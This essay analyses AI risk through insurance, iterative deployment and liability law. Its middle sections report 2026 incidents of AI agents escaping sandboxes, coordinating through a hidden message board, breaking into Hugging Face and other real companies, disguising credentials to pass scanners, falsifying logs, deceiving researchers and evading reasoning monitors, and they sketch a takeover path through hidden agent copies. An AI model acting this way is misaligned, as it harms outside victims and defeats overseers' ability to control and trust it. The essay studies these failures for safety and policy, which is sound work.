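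This case is close to ideal for a skeptic because the loss was enormous, yet the claimants accepted money and the company survived. The loss was also more than 100,000 times as large as the $14,000 scam in Ontario, so this one event would make up a large part of the total known dollar losses from AI. But copyright claims and deepfake scams are very different risks, and no insurer would price them together.

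Injury cases involve less money, but the harm is harder to repair. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed the product to foster psychological dependency, and other families have brought similar cases. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a single day, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyzes those suits together with five private complaints. OpenAI has not lost these cases, and other developers may prefer to settle. According to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework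 for AI*, the parties in a case over another chatbot agreed to settle after a federal court in Florida allowed negligence claims to proceed. Trout and colleagues expect wrongful death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

Money can fully settle some of these losses. An author who accepts payment for a copied book, or a solar company that recovers its lost profits, is roughly back where they started. A scam victim could be too, if the scammer could be found and had kept the money. A company can afford to pay the parents of a dead child, but nobody can repair the harm. Other harms never reach a court. Trout and colleagues note that diffuse social harms do not interest insurers because nobody can sue over them, so the readers who lost independent news in Turkey would have no claim to file. The record therefore supports the claim that surviving institutions have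 so far been able to carry on after every one of these harms, but not the broader claim that AI harms are repairable.

### Why small losses reveal little about the largest

If nearly all of an insurer's recorded AI losses are small, they provide little evidence of how much worse the next one could be. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) faced this problem with self-driving vehicles. It rated 96% of recorded incidents as negligible or minor and only three as substantial, so the severity ratings provided very little information about serious accidents.

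The Pareto distribution, a standard model of losses with rare extremes, shows why this matters. It gives the probability that a loss L exceeds some amount x as

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest possible loss and a, the tail index, measures how quickly large losses become rare. When a is 2, losses above 200 are a quarter as common as losses above 100. When a is 1.1, they are almost half as common. A lower index means a heavier tail.

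With m set at 1, the two cases compare as follows.

| | a = 2 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Average loss | 2 | 11 |
| Share of all loss from the largest 1% of events | 10% | 66% |
| Reserve that covers 999 events in 1,000 | 32 | 534 |
| Expected loss above that reserve | 1.6% | 49% |

The ordinary losses are similar in both cases, but the reserves differ by a factor of about 17. The most troubling difference, in the last row, is how much loss lies beyond the reserve. Both reserves cover 999 events in 1,000, but the remaining event exceeds the reserve by a trivial amount on average in the first case, while almost half of all expected loss lies beyond the reserve in the second.

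An insurer might not find out for a long time that it is in the heavier-tailed world. After 100 losses, there is about a 90% chance that none has exceeded 534. The largest would typically be around 92, so the insurer might reasonably conclude that a reserve of 534 was excessive.

If a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then doesn't settle as the record grows, but jumps whenever an extremely large loss occurs. A premium based on past averages therefore can't be relied on to cover future claims.

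### Tail indices for cyberattacks, banks and AI

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects researchers' estimates of tail indices for several kinds of loss, and many are below 1. A study of banks' operational losses, which include fraud and system failures, found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight business lines. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly so at the usual statistical standard. Studies of cyber losses found indices of 0.6 to 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents.

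Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison to AI losses, since both involve software faults that can affect many users and attackers who look for them. But the evidence on cyber losses is mixed. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found infinite-mean behavior in most business sectors. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analyzed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a finite mean, which they regard as a necessary condition for insurance. Some of the difference may come from the databases, since the people who report crimes to the police differ from the companies whose losses make the news.

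Nobody appears to have published a tail index estimated from actual AI losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which tries to price insurance for AI agents, takes its severity scale from cyber and software incidents and doesn't estimate real claim rates. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting with data on an older technology, adding a small chance of extreme failure, and letting experts choose how heavy to make the tail. Trout and colleagues say only that AI losses "could become heavy-tailed" if companies do little to control the worst risks.

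More data would improve estimates of the tail only slowly. The usual method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest 1% to 5% of losses. If researchers had dollar figures for 100 comparable AI losses, they would be estimating the tail from about five of them, and the typical error would be nearly half the estimate itself. A true tail index of 1.1 could easily come out anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6, a range that includes values at which insurance would work comfortably and values at which it would be impossible. The existing databases can't supply even 100 such dollar figures. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for instance, rates each incident's severity on ten kinds of harm, from physical to democratic, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). Such ratings may help compare incidents, but one can't fit a distribution of dollar losses to them.

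### Does a limit on losses rescue the reserve?

A good objection to this is that every real loss is finite. A chatbot that handles refunds for one airline can't lose more than the airline has at stake, and the world contains only so much money. So the heavy tail must end somewhere, perhaps early enough for a reserve to cover the losses.

Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better and that imposing a limit on losses can give unstable or misleading results. How much the limit helps depends on how high it is.

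In the heavier-tailed case, with a smallest loss of $1 million and a reserve of $534 million, the share of expected loss above the reserve falls from 49% to 19% if no loss can exceed $10 billion. If the limit is $1 trillion, the share falls only to 33%. For a single company's chatbot, the limit may be far below $10 billion, which would make losses above the reserve quite manageable.

At an index of 0.7, the upper end of the cyber estimates, the average loss is finite once there is a limit, but it rises from about $50 million with a limit of $10 billion to about $208 million with a limit of $1 trillion. The fair premium therefore roughly quadruples because of an assumption about events that nobody has seen. An insurer can protect itself by writing a limit into its policy, but the customer or the victim then bears the excess.

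The limit for AI depends on how much a single failure can affect. Trout and colleagues give some comparisons from outside AI. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost it roughly $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion. The skeptic's reply works well for failures that stay inside one firm, but much less well for failures that thousands of firms share.

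### When many firms rely on one model

If 1,000 firms pool their risks and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million, the group loses an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, a common fund of about $21 million will cover the group's losses in 999 years out of 1,000, so each firm needs to contribute only $21,000. With 10,000 firms, the contribution drops to about $13,000 each, because losses per firm vary less from year to year in a larger group.

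Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that the model itself fails. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the other year the firms lose $1 billion between them. The fund has to hold the full $1 million for each firm, and adding more firms doesn't reduce that amount. This is the extreme case of the correlated defaults in the Basel formula.

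AI is moderately close to this extreme. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. CSIS considers the risk of a shared failure more like terrorism or a pandemic than like ordinary accidents. A mild shared failure occurred in 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more agreeable. The model flattered users and reinforced some people's delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update a week later.

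That quick reversal is also one reason shared failures may be less dangerous than the simple example implies. Trout and colleagues add that each provider maintains several model families that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so hidden flaws have less time to accumulate. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and attacks that work on models from many developers, but none had caused a major loss when the report appeared in July 2026.

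Backups work best against outages, which everyone notices. They help much less when an agent keeps running but produces plausible wrong answers, and Trout and colleagues report that agent failures are often silent in this way. Many companies can also suffer losses at once without a faulty model. A single appeals court ruling could increase the liability of every company that uses AI, and a new model that finds software flaws could expose everyone who runs the affected software.

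The chance of a shared loss can also grow as firms add agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms that depend on one software service. If misaligned agents cause N incidents a year on average, and each has a probability s of disrupting the service for everyone, the yearly probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−sN)

If each incident has a 1% chance of causing a common loss, the chance of at least one common loss in a year is 18% with 20 incidents and 63% with 100. A firm that deploys more agents raises the risk for all the others but bears only its own share of the damage, so it has too little reason to limit deployment.

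Pooling can fail even when losses are independent, if the tail is heavy enough. Suppose each of 100 firms in a pool suffers one loss a year, with a tail index of 0.7 and no upper limit. To cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000, each firm would have to contribute about seven times as much as it would need to reserve on its own, because each new member adds another chance of a loss larger than everyone's combined contributions. A low enough limit on each firm's loss removes this effect, but it doesn't address a failure that hits all the firms at once.

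### Pricing disasters before they happen

If past losses can't show how large rare losses could be, one could try to estimate them by imagining specific disasters. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of judging future risks only by past ones the "Lucretius problem". They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose continually moving events from the third group into the second by having one team write detailed scenarios. A separate team of insurance underwriters would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, so that nobody assesses a disaster they invented.

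Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two coauthors turned this into a policy proposal in August 2026. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy for AI an exercise it already runs for terrorism. Congress created a federal terrorism insurance program after the September 11 attacks, and each year the Treasury Department describes an attack that has never happened and asks insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers receive exact coordinates and must consider property damage, lost business and disability claims.

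Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. In one modeled case, an attack on nuclear plants that released a large amount of radiation, total losses exceeded $240 billion. An AI version might cover a case in which a widely used model corrupted financial records for three days before anyone noticed, which would give Congress and insurers a loss estimate to debate. Carpenter and his coauthors also expect underwriters to restrain exaggerated fears, since people who price risks for a living will be hard to persuade with vague stories about doom.

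Nuclear insurance offers some precedent for pricing rare events. Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s nuclear insurers rated the risk of incidents remarkably accurately despite having very little data, and they attribute much of this to on-site inspections and engineering staff. AI insurers would need similar inspections and expertise, but models change much faster than reactors.

The larger problem is that the terrorism exercise estimates what an event would cost but not how likely it is. A $240 billion disaster adds $240 million to the expected yearly loss if it happens once in 1,000 years, and $4.8 billion if it happens once in 50 years. Insurers have decades of experience with damaged buildings and interrupted businesses, so their cost estimates deserve some trust. Their probability estimates would be much closer to guesses, and would be hard to check if the disaster never came.

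Carpenter and his coauthors admit that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, which would make it hard to apply a method designed for one explosion in one place. They reply that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and that the only way to find out is to try. Trying would cost a few million dollars a year, so their argument is hard to dispute. The method would probably work best for something like a long outage at a major AI provider, where insurers can add up the affected customers and their lost income. It would help least with a permanent loss of human control, which has no finite price to estimate.

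## What AI failures in use have taught so far

Insurers can debate the cost of an imagined disaster, but a real failure also shows which safeguard failed. Skeptics of strict regulation count on developers to learn from real failures while these are still small. In 2026, AI models under test broke into other organizations' computers several times, so there is now a record for checking whether developers do learn from such failures.

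### The loop and what it needs

In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system to a limited group, observes what happens, diagnoses and corrects any failures, and then releases it again, usually to more people.

People can't learn from failures that nobody sees, and small failures teach them little about preventing large ones if the two have little in common. For example, people can learn almost nothing from a thousand invented court citations about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

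The loop also takes time. If a failure recurs every T days on average and correcting it takes C days, the developer should expect about C/T repeats before the correction is in place. If a fix takes a month, a fault that appears once a year probably won't return before then, while one that appears daily will return about thirty times. This estimate is optimistic for AI agents that can leave each other notes, since each attempt may start where the last one ended.

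### OpenAI's doctrine

OpenAI has defended this approach for years. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so that people could adapt while the stakes were still fairly low.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, is the fullest statement of the doctrine, which depends on progress being continuous. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case developers would learn little from weak systems, and it treated even GPT-2, an early language model, with outsized caution. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that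 it might someday limit a risky model to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

The latest general version is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by OpenAI's chief executive. Altman calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out. He extends it to resilience, saying that society should contend with each new level of capability, for example by using AI to secure important software. He adds that this is not the company's only safety strategy. He also expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety problems before going any further, which is in effect a prevention-first rule for those periods.

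OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which the company had put into limited internal use. In one task, which involved a contest, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer it ran in, and posted the results on a public website, as the contest's instructions asked. In another task, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

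OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behavior. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the rest low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

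The loop worked as intended here, but even then OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already read it, and several later record entries used the model's method. This did no harm because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the tests in sandboxes, without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of the sandboxes, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test.

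According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started more than two months earlier, on May 8, when an agent in training received a task that it could not complete without internet access. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. On May 12 another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became a message board. By May 26 agents had used the service to reach the internet.

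People noticed signs of this several times before OpenAI stopped the tests.

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| June 27 | OpenAI responders, after an automated alert | A test whose agents were using the package service to communicate and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
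| July 5 | OpenAI responders, after an outage | Agents with administrator-level control of the package service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An unusually automated attack on its own systems | Disclosed the attack |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI responders, after another alert | Suspicious account activity, then stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

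The alert on June 27 is the hardest to reconcile with the doctrine. Two weeks before the main break-in, responders had traced the activity to a particular test, but the test continued. The failure then recurred almost immediately after the July repairs, before OpenAI could diagnose it. Rebuilding the package service erased the message board, but agents made another on July 8, a day after testing resumed. They also regained internet access through a different flaw.

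Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. By July 19, other agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

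This failure was bounded in size. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, though nobody could be sure of recalling the copied data. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses. The $100 million was for future defenses, so it doesn't measure the damage.

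METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise. But they wrongly inferred from a paper about the test that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the attacking agents were looking for information about the scorer.

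OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised any score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the persistence to exercises that may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. A few agents declined to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical".

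Fixing the problem took longer than the break-in. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down by July 23, but then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI had already announced a slower pace in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, partly because of a separate concern that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

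Many models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of this reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. New training rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

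### A security failure or a warning shot

Cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed OpenAI. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Cris Thomas of the software security firm Semgrep, who pointed out that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, an AI scientist who has audited systems like those in nuclear plants, called sandboxes "notoriously insecure". Nuclear operators often physically disconnect such systems from the internet, while OpenAI's sandbox was connected to a service with internet access.

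Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely accept this. Their September essay argues that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not used them adequately. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They think society should identify specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, and defend against each one. They consider hacking urgent because agents can do it by themselves.

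But Kapoor and Narayanan don't think old security practices will be enough. They think methods for controlling agents will have to improve as the agents do, and that developers will have to turn research into usable tools and reorganize so that staff use them. They also expect an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than one spent on alignment, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

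Their most important claim for the larger dispute is what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue behavior became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If this pattern holds, society will usually see a clumsy version of a dangerous behavior before a competent one. They count the fierce public reaction to small damage as support for their view, but leave open whether companies will change.

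They also concede several mistakes. Their original essay paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, before any customer has adopted the system. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. The first mistake matters most here, because slow adoption does not protect against a model that escapes from a laboratory test.

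OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the independent investigators, describes having expected a few agents that had broken out separately. The investigators instead found more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and agents that gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

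Six months earlier, the known cases of cheating mostly involved single agents editing a test or opening a file they weren't supposed to see. Cotra writes that, compared with those cases, this incident "feels like" more than half the way to a full AI takeover. Another such jump could motivate agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and Cotra expects the best agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The group might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of how later models are developed, and by then governments and armies might depend on those models too.

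Cotra's forecast extrapolates from one large jump, and each later step happens only if people miss what the agents are doing. More troubling, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied. These were crude attempts to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators, so the next serious incident may come without clear warning.

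The two readings agree on most of the facts but differ on whether clumsy failures will keep coming before competent ones. The evidence favors the security reading's explanation of what happened in July. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and controls could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI was checking its monitors against an incident it already understood. Monitoring also achieves little if the people alerted let the test continue, as they did on June 27.

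Cotra has the stronger argument about the future. These agents were easy to catch partly because they weren't hiding from people, so catching them is weak evidence that anyone would catch agents that were hiding. The investigators also studied only July 7 to July 13, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan note that details of many other episodes had surfaced by mid-September, including agents that communicated through an old wiki.

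### Anthropic's four incidents

In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop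 may have been luck. In the remaining incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's first explanation of three incidents found among 141,006 test runs was wrong, or at least too lenient. In its July report, the company regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later tested this explanation on Mythos 5 by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real, then running the model again. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified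 finishing the task and was reckless about the consequences.

Some of the assessment's findings support the skeptics. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

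The findings on how well developers detect failures are worse. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Its initial search missed the January incident, which it found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This weakness also matters for OpenAI, which relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning. Anthropic's other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior.

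### Whether lessons traveled between companies

Anthropic clearly learned from OpenAI's disclosure. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic searched its old test runs after the disclosure. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, nine days after OpenAI went public, and later built a test based partly on the Hugging Face attack. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own break-ins.

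Earlier warnings had spread less well, both within OpenAI and between rival companies. In April Anthropic revealed that a version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorized access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI "for a while". Yet in July OpenAI was still running dangerous tests without the monitoring it used for most of its internal coding agents.

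No law required OpenAI to tell anyone. Booth reports that new laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. These thresholds exclude most near misses, which are incidents with limited harm that show how a much larger one could happen. Trial and correction has the most to gain from these cases.

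METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major developers. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement is broader than the investigation at OpenAI because it covers material from outside the period of the incidents.

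Shared lessons also have to cover more than one cause of failure. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so fixing the connection error in Anthropic's tests would not have prevented those actions.

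### A shelved model and a model that recognizes tests

The best evidence that correction works came in September. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

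In June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue. Three months later, the company shelved a model it had planned to release because the results were bad, even though it faced competition and no regulator forced it to. The timing suggests that it had learned from what happened that summer, although it may have had other reasons.

The decision is weaker support for iterative deployment itself, because OpenAI found the problem without any customer having to use GPT-6.1 Astra. The company tested the model, set a standard and refused to release what fell below it, which is prevention by the developer. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was calling for limits on how capable superintelligence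 becomes relative to people. OpenAI still learns from use, but it now wants more of the safety work done before release.

That makes the reliability of tests more important, and the evidence on it is less encouraging. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new model got about the same results as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But the system card (the developer's safety report), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

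Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations that it believes are real, but in only 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of its tests, the developer will measure a misbehavior rate of 5.5%. If a later version recognizes 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although the model is just as dangerous in use. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it. But a developer can't tell from the falling rate alone whether the model behaves better or has only become better at spotting tests.

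Tests can also err in the opposite direction, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may expect no one to get hurt and behave worse than it would in reality. In Anthropic's incidents, the models wrote that the internet was a simulation and attacked real companies. More realistic tests reduce both errors but can't eliminate them while models are also getting better at telling tests from reality.

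Developers can rely more on watching models in limited real use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. This avoids the artificial setting of tests, but a model can still evade or mislead monitors, and any harm is real. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the company will act on a bad test result, but good results, such as the one that allowed the release of Astra's successor, have become harder to trust.

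## How liability could discipline developers, and where it stops

No court or regulator made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and a different company might have released it. Skeptics of strict regulation need a way to discipline less restrained developers, and liability is the obvious one.

### How the prospect of damages induces care

Suppose an AI agent has an expected harm of $10 million to people outside the company that built it, and the developer could cut that to $4 million by adding a $3 million monitor. A developer that never pays for the harm gains nothing by buying the monitor. If it had to pay, it would buy the monitor to save $6 million in expected damages. It would still rightly turn down a second $3 million monitor that prevented only another $1 million of harm.

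Negligence and strict liability can both lead a developer to install the first monitor. Under negligence, installing it counts as reasonable care, so victims bear the remaining $4 million in expected harm, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for that too. If the agent would earn $2 million after the cost of the monitor, a negligence rule lets the developer profit from a product that does more harm than it earns. Strict liability turns that profit into an expected loss of $2 million, so the developer keeps the agent off the market.

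Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains the limits of negligence using car accidents. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether someone driving alone needed an SUV. A court is similarly unlikely to find a developer negligent just for building a powerful model. The victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system.

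Product liability is nominally strict, but Weil expects it to work much like negligence for AI, because victims would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Product liability also covers only products that someone sells. He therefore prefers a third doctrine, for "abnormally dangerous activities", which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts could apply it to training and deploying unpredictable AI systems without departing far from existing law, but Weil doubts they will on their own.

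The break-in at Hugging Face shows how negligence can work. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue on June 27, so a plaintiff could point to a specific precaution that the company failed to take. Product liability falls short here because OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them. Europe has a similar gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules there after the agent incidents, including rules for harm during testing. The European Union had earlier withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

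### Why liability suits the skeptical case

A regulator who writes a safety rule has to predict what will go wrong and know how to prevent it, and may require useless precautions while missing valuable ones. Under liability, the developer makes these judgments and pays damages if it gets them wrong. Weil argues that this puts the burden on the people who know most about the models, since the government can't easily hire comparable expertise. If AI does little harm, developers will owe little in damages, whereas a licensing system imposes its costs either way.

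Weil, who previously worked on carbon taxes, doesn't want a similar tax on AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can tax it by weight, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He thinks two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but that a victim can often identify the system that did the harm. A tax on size would charge careful and careless developers alike, while damages fall on the developer whose model hurt someone.

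Strict liability also gives developers a reason to research better safety practices. A developer can satisfy a negligence standard by adopting established practices, but under strict liability it pays for all the harm it causes, even if it followed them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also favor liability. Weil, who takes the danger of extinction far more seriously than they do, reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks neither regulators nor developers yet know how to make very capable AI safe.

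### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

Liability deters a developer less when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. If a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But victims could collect at most $50 billion, so the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, 5% of what would give it the full incentive to prevent the harm. Such a company is called judgment-proof because it can't pay the damages a court could award. A $200 million safeguard that removed the whole risk would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, but it would save the developer only $50 million in expected payments.

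The 5% is the developer's worth divided by the harm, so it doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is. The shortfall also affects which precautions the developer will choose. Halving the probability of the disaster saves the developer $25 million in expected payments. Reducing the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would help everyone else more, but it saves the developer nothing because it goes bankrupt either way.

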